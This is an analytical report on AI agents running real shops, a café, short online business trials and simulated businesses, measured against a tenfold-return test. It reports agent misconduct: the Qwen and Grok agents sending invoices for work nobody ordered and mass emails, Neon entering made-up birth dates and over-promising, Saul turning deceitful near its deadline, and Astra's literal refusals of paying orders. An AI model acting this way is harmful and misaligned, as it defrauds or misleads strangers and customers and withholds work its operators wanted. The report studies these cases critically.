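Other choices probably reduced Luna's sales. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the label underneath gave the regular price as $25. Luna originally planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask. The employees overruled it and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices.

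An employee also started the shop's displays of paintings by local artists, with Luna's approval. The shop sells some local work on consignment, paying the maker only after a sale, which suits a business with limited cash.

### The dismissal

In August 2026 Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Luna was generally lenient. It answered late arrivals with "no worries", granted days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money.

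Andon Labs called this the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human, but Pirate Wires reports that Luna acted only after human prompting. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna then issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision.

Under the strict reading, a person could carry out the dismissal, since Andon Labs is the legal employer. The prompting is a clearer breach, because a manager's job includes noticing that an employee is late three times out of four.

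### What the $100,000 paid for

Schäfer reported in September, citing the German magazine Spiegel, that just under $62,000 of the $100,000 remained after about four months. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, and Anthropic had charged about $26,000 for running the model. The balance gives a multiple of 0.62 and a log score of −0.21.

The Hustle says instead that the shop was "down $62k" after four months. That would leave $38,000, a multiple of 0.38 and a log score of −0.42. One of the two sources probably confused the balance with the loss. Schäfer's version is more likely right because it states both the original sum and how much of it was left.

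The $62,000 balance can't include every cost. With $25,000 of revenue, $63,000 must have gone out. Four months of rent is $30,000, and the model bill is $26,000. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that Luna had also spent about $15,000 on stock by late April. These three costs total $71,000 before any wages, so somebody must have paid at least some of them from another account.

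Rent is the most likely omission. Good Morning America treated the lease as a cost on top of the money spent on stock. An anonymous visitor wrote on the forum Hacker News that the losses displayed in the shop excluded rent and employee costs. Luna told Sherwood News that its margin covers the rent, but it may have been describing the business model rather than the bookkeeping.

Whether wages come out of the shop's budget is less certain. Fortune reported that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, but the company could still charge their wages to the shop. Andon Market is open 56 hours a week, according to its website, so staffing it with one person at $24 an hour for 17 weeks would cost roughly $23,000 before payroll taxes. The true figure is probably higher, since Luna hired more than one person.

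The model bill could be inside or outside the balance. The table shows what happens to the score as each missing cost comes off.

| Costs deducted | Cash left | Multiple | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in the reported balance | $62,000 | 0.62 | −0.21 |
| Also four months' rent | $32,000 | 0.32 | −0.49 |
| Also estimated wages | $9,000 | 0.09 | −1.05 |
| Also the model bill, if not already counted | −$17,000 | Below zero | None (total loss) |

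The first row shows the reported result. If the balance leaves out both rent and wages, the multiple is at most 0.09 on the strict reading, and Luna may have lost more than it started with.

Even this treatment of the lease is generous, because it counts rent only for the months the shop used. If the shop had closed after four months, Andon Labs would still have owed $240,000 for the remaining 32 months, unless it could sublet the space or negotiate a way out. Charging the whole sum to a four-month trial would be too harsh, since the premises still have value to another tenant. A fair account would include the rent for the trial period and list the remaining commitment separately.

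### Start-up spending and trading losses

A new shop has to spend money before it can sell anything, so an early loss may be a poor measure of its manager. Bloomberg reported in April that Andon Market had lost about $13,000. This matches Good Morning America's figures of about $15,000 for stock and $2,000 of revenue, so most of the loss came from buying opening stock, which the shop might still sell.

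After four months the balance had fallen by $38,000. About $25,000 of that, or two-thirds, came after the opening weeks. Some of it may have been spent on more equipment or improvements, but start-up spending does not explain most of the fall. The $25,000 is close to the $26,000 model bill. If that bill came out of the balance, the shop's sales after April roughly covered its other purchases, but not its rent or wages.

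Luna calculated in April that the shop would need to make around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. If Luna meant sales, that estimate was far too low. At a 35% margin, $500 of sales leaves $175, or about $5,250 a month, which is less than the rent. Rent, one employee and the model bill together cost nearly $20,000 a month. Covering them at that margin would take about $1,900 of sales a day, and the shop averaged a little over $200.

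Even if the model were free, the shop would need to sell about $1,270 a day, roughly six times what it sold. A better manager could narrow the gap by choosing stock more carefully and raising sales.

Like the office machines, the shop was too small to pass the tenfold test under any manager, although a good one might have lost less. Even before rent and wages, a profit of $900,000 at a 35% margin requires about $2.6 million of sales. The average item sold for about $31, so Luna would have had to sell around 82,000 items. Over four months of eight-hour days, that is more than 80 an hour.

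### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona's café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). As at the shop, the agent, Mona, took over premises that came with a lease. The AFP report *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* (Nova News) says that Mona then requested permits, created the menu and found suppliers. It also worked out that the café would need a person to make the coffee.

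Mona handled much of this well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers and secured a permit for outdoor seating. Luna, however, still had no permits for its awning and sign when Schäfer's article appeared, and an employee thought a human manager would have obtained them long before.

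The café spent its money much faster than the shop. By early May it had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of just over $21,000, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. That gives a multiple of at most about 0.24 and a log score of about −0.62. The café had spent about $21,700 in less than a month, much of it on one-time setup costs. Andon Labs hoped the finances would level out once the setup costs ended.

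### Over-ordering and the model's memory

Mona bought some supplies that the café could not use. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a business with only a few employees. In the first week Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the egg episode from Andon Labs' own account, which adds that the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

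Bread was a more damaging problem, because over-ordering wastes stock and missed orders lose sales. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it missed the order and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suggested that the cause was Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. If the record of a napkin purchase no longer fits in the window and the agent has no other record of how many napkins are in the cupboard, it may buy them again.

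This is a good explanation for duplicate orders, but it doesn't account for the eggs. Mona bought those in the first week, and the mistake was not checking whether the kitchen could cook them. It also doesn't explain the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. Mona remembered that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling but chose a bad solution.

Luna's mistakes had a similar mix of causes. It forgot its own lateness policy, which looks like a memory failure. But it also kept reordering bottled water until an Andon Labs employee asked it to consider whether the shop needed any. Luna then cancelled the order and offered customers free tap water. A reliable stock record would stop an agent from buying what it already has, but the agent must also question orders it has placed many times before.

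Mona's mistakes also created work for other people. Willison, who criticised the experiment on ethical grounds, notes that Mona sent "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers. Any time suppliers spend dealing with such messages does not appear in the café's accounts.

### From a busy opening to fewer than ten sales a day

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a more cheerful account three days after Landymore's article described Mona as driving the café out of business. The two articles cover roughly the same opening period and are compatible, since customers were coming in but Mona was spending money faster than they brought it in. Sales of $5,700 in a little over three weeks come to about $240 a day, slightly more than Andon Market averaged.

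By November, sales had fallen to fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. If each customer spent $10, nine purchases would bring in $90, less than half the spring rate. Setup costs can't explain so few customers seven months after opening, though they were a reasonable explanation for the balance in May.

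Novelty is a more likely explanation. Many early customers came because they found the idea of an AI manager amusing, and that amusement fades after a visit or two. Luna conceded the same about the San Francisco shop 13 days after it opened, writing in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* that curiosity had brought people in once and quality would have to bring them back.

The café probably could not have stayed open until November on its own money. It had less than $5,000 in May, and by autumn its sales on many days did not cover the cost of the model. Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills, and any such payments would be subtracted from the final balance. The May multiple of 0.24 therefore probably overstates the café's performance over the longer period.

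| Measure | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Date of balance | After about four months | Early May, within a month of opening |
| Reported balance | Just under $62,000 | Less than $5,000 |
| Sales by then | About $25,000 | More than $5,700 |
| Multiple | 0.62; 0.09 or lower after estimated rent and wages | At most 0.24 |
| Log score | −0.21; −1.05 or lower after estimated rent and wages | −0.62 or lower |

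### Who runs the shop

The evidence falls between two claims about who makes the businesses' decisions. Petersson told Fortune that the businesses had zero human "decision-makers", while some critics suspect that people at Andon Labs make the important decisions and Luna provides the publicity.

Luna appears to make most routine decisions. It wrote in its post that in one week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed consignment deals and changed staff schedules without prior human approval. Its worst purchases, such as 1,000 toilet seat covers, support this account, because a person checking each order would presumably have questioned them.

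People approve Luna's larger decisions. Luna told Sherwood News that it needed sign-off from a board of Andon Labs staff for major spending, policy changes and new opening hours. Moneywise reports that the company's operations team approves significant purchases. The board also corrects Luna's approach. One member told it to stop deferring everything and make its own decisions.

Luna's statements deserve some caution. It called itself the shop's owner, but said in the same interview that Andon Labs owned the business outright. Its voice agent, Wren, had promised to call the reporter back, although the system could not make outgoing calls. Luna's statements about the board are more credible than most because they weaken its claim to independence and match Moneywise's reporting.

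Suleyman's reading allows people to give approvals of this kind and to sign the lease. The employees' decision to overrule Luna on price tags fits that reading less well, because it was a business decision rather than an approval. The strict reading rules out both the approvals and the price-tag decision, though the staff Luna hired could still stock shelves and serve customers if the shop paid them.

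### Research and publicity

Andon Labs describes both businesses as research. Its founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they did not want to build a chain of AI-run shops. They expected AI managers to come anyway and wanted to measure "how much autonomy an A.I. can responsibly hold". Luna, however, told Sherwood News that the long-term vision might include Andon Markets in other cities.

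A Hacker News commenter called the shop a "marketing stunt", and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for it beyond promoting Andon Labs. He admitted that writing about it helped the company too. The shop's website placed links to coverage by the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News above its description of the goods.

Both descriptions can be true. Andon Labs makes money by testing AI models for the companies that make them, so a famous experiment also advertises its services. But the company publishes the shop's finances, which models it uses and the instructions it gives them, which is more than a publicity stunt would need. The founders' low expectations also fit a research project better than an attempt to get rich from retail. Each business is a single trial, though, with no comparable shop under a human manager,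 so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was Luna's fault and how much came from the rent and location.

The publicity also affects the score. Luna got a front-page story in the New York Times because it was an AI, and that coverage is worth far more than the advertising an ordinary boutique with $100,000 could afford. Luna still averaged fewer than seven sales a day. An equally poor manager without the coverage would probably have sold less.

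## Short trials in which agents start their own businesses

Andon Market and the café had to pay for leases and staff, and their customers had to be nearby. An online business avoids both problems and is closer to what Suleyman described in 2023. In three trials in 2026, agents received between $300 and $1,000 per business and could sell online. Andon Labs ran the largest, Make Me a Million-Bench, in which agents started fifteen businesses. Bottleneck Labs ran the other two, one with an existing iPhone app and one with seven agents that began without a product. None of the businesses made a profit, and the longest trial lasted 77 hours.

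### The Pion platform

Make Me a Million-Bench ran on Pion, the software Andon Labs uses for its own AI-run businesses. Andon Labs opened Pion to outsiders in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the announcement, which calls Pion an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". An owner hands a business to agents that keep working indefinitely, and Pion gives the agents email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure computer.

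Andon Labs wanted to see agents try many more kinds of business than it could run itself. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the company had spent about two years asking when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own. Supervised AI businesses might make goods and services cheaper, but an AI with bad aims could use its profits to pursue them. Andon Labs also accepted that many unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and it argued that strong automated monitoring had to be in place first.

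### Tools and rules of the contest

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026, each with a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and a Stripe account for processing card payments. The agents could also start sub-agents to do parts of the work.

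The rules banned cold outreach, which means contacting strangers to sell them something. Refunds had to be easy, and customers had to receive their order within 24 hours. The product also had to be something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

The 24-hour rule excluded most of the work in Suleyman's test, since nobody can design a product, have a factory make it and ship it in a day. Several of the agents' businesses had names that advertised speed, such as Translated by Tomorrow, Same Day Funeral Programs and DayRun Print.

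### Twelve sales and fifteen losses

Together, the fifteen businesses made 12 sales, took in $825.91 and lost $2,742. They started with $15,000 and finished with $12,258, a multiple of 0.82 and a log score of −0.09 before running cost. According to Andon Labs, every business lost money, from $18 at Exhibit Volume, run by Astra, to $503 at Same Day Funeral Programs, run by Fable.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
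|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $697.91 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Average spending per business (revenue plus loss) | $89 | $342 | $282 |
| Multiple before running cost | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Log score before running cost | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Fable sold something at four of its five businesses, while the other two models had ten businesses between them and sold something at one. If all fifteen businesses had been equally likely to make a sale, a result this favourable to Fable would occur about 2% of the time. Fable's larger budget explains little of its lead over Neon, because Neon spent almost as much per business and made one sale.

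### From an idea to four sales

Rescheck Desk, one of Fable's businesses, is the easiest to follow from idea to sale. It appears to be the business that sold builders energy-code permit reports, which show that a planned building meets energy-use rules. The idea suited the contest because an agent can email a report within a day, and a permit office is unlikely to accept a chatbot's answer instead.

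Every business that made a sale, including Rescheck Desk, found its customers through Google Ads. Advertisers on Google typically pay for each click, whether or not the visitor buys anything. Rescheck Desk made four sales for $316, or $79 each, and lost $134, so it must have spent about $450, or about $112 per sale.

The result of this kind of advertising depends on a short sum:

profit per click = conversion rate × (price − cost of delivery) − cost of the click

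Fable's average conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a purchase, was 1.7%, according to Faisal. If that average held for Rescheck Desk, its four sales took about 235 clicks. Each click brought in about $1.34 on average and cost up to $1.91, so buying more clicks would have increased the loss.

Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for a business run by people at about 4%. At that rate, the same 235 clicks would have produced nine sales worth about $710 and a profit of about $260. Fable's five businesses together would have made about 26 sales instead of 11, and their average loss would have fallen from $203 to about $14, so low conversion accounts for most of Fable's loss.

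Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, and a seller with a true rate of 4% would make so few sales from that many clicks less than one time in a thousand. But the 4% figure is only a rough benchmark for a new business, because many of the sites behind such averages have customer reviews and familiar names, which a three-day-old site lacks.

A high price did not guarantee a profit either. Same Day Funeral Programs took in the most revenue in the contest, $338 from two orders, but spent about $840 to get those orders.

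### Why the model that sold nothing ranked first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. Since no business earned back what it spent, the easiest way to rank well was to spend very little. Astra spent just $65 per business on advertising. An entrant that spent nothing would have beaten Astra, with a multiple of 1 and a log score of 0.

Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the company thinks Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

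Some of Astra's other decisions support that view. It applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time. Refusing an order doesn't recover the money spent on advertising to get it, so a refusal saves money only if filling the order would cost more than the customer pays. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, which must have limited the services it could use.

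Spending little was still the better choice over 77 hours, given how badly the other models' advertising performed. In a longer trial it could easily be the worse choice, because advertising also shows an owner what people will buy. Rescheck Desk lost $134, but Fable learned that some builders would pay $79 for a report. The contest ended before Fable could profit from this information. With six more months, it could have closed its weaker businesses, improved the Rescheck Desk site and advertised again.

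Inactivity has no such advantage in the tenfold test, because an agent that does nothing fails. The three models were also similarly far from passing. Astra would have needed a further 11-fold gain and Neon a further 13-fold gain.

### No human help and 21 requests for it

Faisal writes that the contest allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it. The ban probably covered business decisions, while the agents could still give a person tasks they were unable or unwilling to do themselves. Faisal's description of Neon supports this, since Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a human. It is unclear how many of Astra's requests were granted.

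Under the strict reading, the content of each request matters more than the number of requests. Accepting a website's terms of service is arguably like signing a contract, which a person may do for the business, so Astra could reasonably ask for that. Granting a request to choose a product or approve an advertisement would break the condition.

Neon was the most independent of the three models, but some of that independence came from dishonesty. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. This conduct fails the honesty condition regardless of Neon's profit. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". A truthful agent faced with such a form must either ask a person or use a different service.

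### One day with an existing app

Bottleneck Labs gave GPT 5.6 Sol an easier start. The agent, nicknamed Saul, took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users, and had 24 hours to grow the business. Saul also received $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual card and full control of a Mac.

Saul began sensibly. It checked the app's cash, users and code and found several things to improve, but decided marketing was a better use of its time. It then failed to reach an audience. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta.

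Saul eventually set up a 50-person campaign on a user-testing service, with an incentive for the testers to pay for the app. The campaign cost $99.50, which matches the drop in Saul's balance. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue. Purchases by the testers would have been a poor measure of demand, because Saul was in effect paying them to be customers.

In the last 12 hours Saul changed the app's price six times. It started with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year, which was reasonable, and ended by making the app free just before the deadline. Free apps attract more installs, and Bottleneck Labs had told Saul to grow the business but had not mentioned profit.

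Some of Saul's problems came from its equipment. The bank's card service was broken, and Saul could not get the security code it needed to pay online. Later, its web browser used up the computer's memory, and Saul lost three hours, an eighth of the run, to the resulting crash. A person also helped with the marketing. When a bot check blocked Saul from a forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, the founder of the support group agreed to post about the app himself.

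### Seven agents with $300 each

In the second trial, seven agents running on different models each received $300 and had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a multiple of 0.83 and a log score of −0.08 before running costs. Their only income was $5 that the agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself.

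The agents had bank accounts, Stripe accounts, email, web search and computers, so they could have built and sold many kinds of product. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times, and their sites had only 11 genuine visitors, while Fable's businesses had about 650 clicks. Even at a 4% conversion rate, 11 visitors would probably produce no sales. The lack of sales is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the products, but it does show how badly the agents marketed them.

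The agent running on GPT 5.6 Sol offered to fix a company's web page within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies. The one running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 did slightly better with CodeProbe, a service that audited software projects. The agent persuaded a developer to recommend CodeProbe publicly in exchange for a free audit.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and the one running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. An agent with no customers could have used that time to find some, though waiting makes sense for a seller that expects replies.

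### Invoices for work that nobody ordered

Some agents relied on mass email to find customers, and the seven sent 2,797 messages between them. The Grok agent did no other marketing. It collected job seekers' addresses from a public hiring thread on Hacker News and advertised a résumé service to them. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day.

After reaching its email providers' limits on bulk messages, the Qwen agent billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered and it had not done. The Grok agent sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices, so they produced no revenue.

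The Qwen agent's invoices came to about 41 times its starting money. If recipients had paid a quarter of the total, it would have collected about $3,090, a tenfold return before running costs. Without conditions on how an agent earns its money, sending those invoices would have been the best strategy in the trial.

Revenue of this kind fails the legality condition. An invoice is a claim that the recipient owes money, and that claim is false if the recipient ordered nothing. Knowingly collecting money on a false claim of debt is fraud in most legal systems. The recipients had already received a free audit, but this did not oblige them to pay for a larger job. The agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that the free audit made it legitimate.

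The mass email is a less clear case. US law generally permits unsolicited commercial email if it is truthful and lets people opt out, while many European countries require consent first. Some sales made this way might be legal, but they would still fail the honesty condition if the agent evaded its email providers' limits or ignored requests to stop. Andon Labs banned cold outreach, which may be one reason its agents behaved better.

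### Running cost

Computation was the largest expense in both Bottleneck Labs trials. The seven agents spent about $2,800 on computation and $360 on everything else, so computation made up 89% of their loss. On average, it cost about $400 to run an agent that had $300 to invest. Saul's bank balances do not account for $347.50 of its loss. That amount is most likely also computation, since Bottleneck Labs counted computation in the headline loss of the later trial, and it would make up 78% of Saul's loss.

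| Trial | Starting cash | Final cash before running cost | Multiple | Log score | After running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make Me a Million-Bench, 15 businesses | $15,000 | $12,258 | 0.82 | −0.09 | Not published |
| Existing app, 24 hours | $350 | $250.50 | 0.72 | −0.15 | −$97 (total loss) |
| Seven agents, 72 hours | $2,100 | $1,740.20 | 0.83 | −0.08 | About −$1,060 (total loss) |

Andon Labs did not publish what its models cost to run. If computation cost $400 per business, the average for the seven agents, the total of $6,000 would lower the multiple from 0.82 to 0.42 and the log score to −0.38. At about $817 per business, the contest would become a total loss. Counting these costs could also move Fable ahead of Astra, if Fable cost at least $115 less per business to run than Astra.

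Charging agents for computation gives them even more reason to stay inactive in a short contest, because a sleeping agent uses almost none. The charge also hurts small trials most. At $400 for three days, an agent would cost about $4,000 a month, somewhat less than the $6,500 a month that Andon Market paid for its model. Few businesses with $1,000 of capital could afford that.

### What three days can show

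A three-day balance is a very poor guide to whether a business would pass the test. A business on course for a tenfold gain in six months grows by only about 4% in 77 hours, or $41 on $1,000, which is less than the price of one permit report. If Exhibit Volume had made one $79 sale at no extra cost, its $18 loss would have been a $61 profit, putting it ahead of that pace.

Short trials also count all the start-up costs but leave out most of the revenue those costs might bring in. A new site needs time to appear in ordinary search results, collect reviews and win repeat customers. But three days is too short to catch every refund or disputed card payment, so some early revenue may not last.

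The time of year makes the contest's results harder to generalise. The contest began on 30 November, and Santa Picked Up, one of Fable's businesses, tied with Rescheck Desk for the most sales. Demand for Santa-themed businesses would probably have collapsed by January.

A deadline can also change how an agent acts. According to Bottleneck Labs, Saul became deceitful as the end approached. An agent with months left has less reason to give its product away or buy fake demand, although it might do both in the final week. A longer trial also exposes failures that a short one may miss, such as the forgotten policies and duplicate orders at Andon Labs' shop and café. Models can keep a business going for longer in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged a final balance of $15,514.70 after a simulated year.

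A three-day trial can show that an agent is able to think of a product, build a site and persuade a stranger to pay. The office shops had not shown this, because their customers were already in the building. Three days is also long enough for serious misconduct to appear, such as the false invoices, but an agent that behaves well for three days may not do so for six months.

Andon Labs concluded that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems fair for breaking even before the cost of running the agent, since Fable would nearly have done so at a typical conversion rate. A tenfold return is much further away. Rescheck Desk received about 73 clicks a day and would have earned about $80 a day at a 4% conversion rate. If demand held, it could have made $9,000 in less than four months, the profit needed for a tenfold return on $1,000. But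 the agent might cost $4,000 a month to run, well above the roughly $2,400 a month it would have earned.

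## Simulated businesses in which models exceed tenfold

AI models have multiplied their starting money more than tenfold in two simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the best models turn $500 into about $16,000 in a year. In CEO-Bench, a simulated software company built at Princeton University, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 turned $1 million into $12.6 million in its best run. Neither result passes the tenfold test, because the money was simulated. Similar models could not break even in real businesses. They did better in the simulations mainly because of what the designers provided, especially a steady supply of customers.

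### A year with one vending machine

A model starts Vending-Bench 2 with $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. Goods arrive at a storage space, and the model moves them into the machine with a tool. Andon Labs charges $2 a day for the location and ends the run early if the model misses the fee for more than 10 days in a row. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

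Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather. Each product also has a base sales volume, a reference price and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to a price change. Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2.50 and has an elasticity of 2. Raising the price 10% to $2.75 cuts sales by about 20% to 8 cans, and revenue falls from $25 to $22. A model can find a good price by trying several and watching the sales.

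Buying stock is harder because some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems in the second version after seeing what happened to its real machines. The best models find good prices, by bargaining or changing supplier, and keep working at the same rate all year.

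GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026, when every model in the top ten had exceeded a tenfold return. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra by mid-November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table adds results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Simulated multiple | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33.0 | 1.52 |
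| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 | 1.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 | 1.35 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 | 1.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19.3 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 | 1.27 |

Astra's average has a margin of error of $1,074, which is more than Carbon's lead, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Both are far below Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, which is about $63,000, or 126 times the starting money.

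These multiples are high largely because $500 is a small starting sum. As in the office shops, one location limits sales however much money the manager has. Astra's profit of about $15,000 would give a multiple of only 1.15 on $100,000, and the strong human strategy would reach about 1.6.

### A software company with hidden customer preferences

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put 16 models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and its goal was to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. A run ended early if the balance fell below zero.

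The model manages NovaMind by writing short programs that call 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also search a database of the company's sales, cancellations and support requests.

The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. An ordinary customer subscribes to a plan only if it meets two conditions:

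price ≤ the customer's maximum price

perceived quality ≥ the quality the customer requires at that price

The model isn't shown these limits and has to infer them from who subscribes, who cancels and what people complain about on a simulated social network. Some groups stay hidden until the model pays for market research. Preferences also drift, so a price that worked in the first month may drive customers away in the tenth.

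Money spent on the product may take weeks to produce revenue, and competitors' responses raise customers' expectations. Competitors match general improvements faster than improvements aimed at one group of customers. Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into targeted improvements, compared with 11% for xAI's Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run.

### Best runs and averages

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and reported the final cash from its best run. They did not publish average final cash, so the last column of the table gives the most it could have been, counting each bankrupt run as zero and every other run as equal to the best.

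| Entrant | Best final cash | Multiple | Log score | Bankrupt runs | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 12.6 | 1.10 | 1 of 3 | At most 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 11.3 | 1.05 | 2 of 3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 2.4 | 0.38 | 1 of 3 | At most 1.6 |
| Program with fixed rules | $15.76 million | 15.8 | 1.20 | Not published | Not published |

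Two models exceeded a tenfold return in their best runs, but neither did so on average. The other 13 models finished below $1 million in every run, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Fable 5's figures are less certain than the others. In June, Chen and colleagues wrote on the project's web page that one Fable 5 run had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had handled some requests in the other two. If the later paper counts the stopped run as a bankruptcy, but the company still had cash when the run stopped, the true average could be above 8.4.

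A model's best run can be misleading, because an investor with a real $1 million would get only one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of its three runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two, both times around day 190. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so differences in luck explain little of the gap between them.

The program with fixed rules and no language model beat every model. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, so it had an advantage over models that got three attempts. Its success still weakens the case that a tenfold return in CEO-Bench demonstrates broad business ability, because a short list of rules can achieve one if it can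 be tuned by rerunning the market, which is impossible in a real market.

CEO-Bench is also easier than Suleyman's test in one respect, because its simulation lasts 500 days, or more than 16 months. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with.

### Why researchers simulate businesses

Andon Labs' founders built the first version of the vending simulation to study long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly at one task for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (2025) argued for a job that has simple steps but lasts for months. If a model can order drinks in the first week but forgets its deliveries in the thirtieth, it isn't failing because ordering drinks is hard. The paper found that performance often deteriorated over long runs.

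Unlike Andon Market, a simulation also lets researchers repeat a trial under equal conditions. Every model in Vending-Bench 2 gets the same $500 and the same location, and several runs show how much each model's results vary. CEO-Bench goes further by giving each part of the simulator its own random numbers, so paid market research, for example, reveals new customer groups in the same order whatever the model does elsewhere.

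Simulation is also cheap. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Andon Market's balance fell by $38,000 in four months, enough to pay for 46 simulated years with Astra or 365 with Sol. Mistakes in a simulation also do no harm, since no real wholesaler loses money when a model lies.

These are good reasons to compare models in simulations, but the final balance is not a forecast of real earnings. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, cautions that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. Results also depend on the program that connects a model to the simulator. Fable 5 did worse in CEO-Bench when Chen and colleagues ran it through Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

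### Customers who are already there

Finding customers is the most important difficulty that the simulations make easier. The vending machine has buyers from the day the model stocks it. In CEO-Bench, a model attracts prospective customers by calling an advertising tool, and the simulator works out how many arrive each day:

expected new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × social media reaction × demand surge × (effect of advertising + word of mouth)

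A model can spend badly under this formula, because it has to discover which groups each advertising channel suits better. But it can always place the advertisement, which Bottleneck Labs' app agent failed to do.

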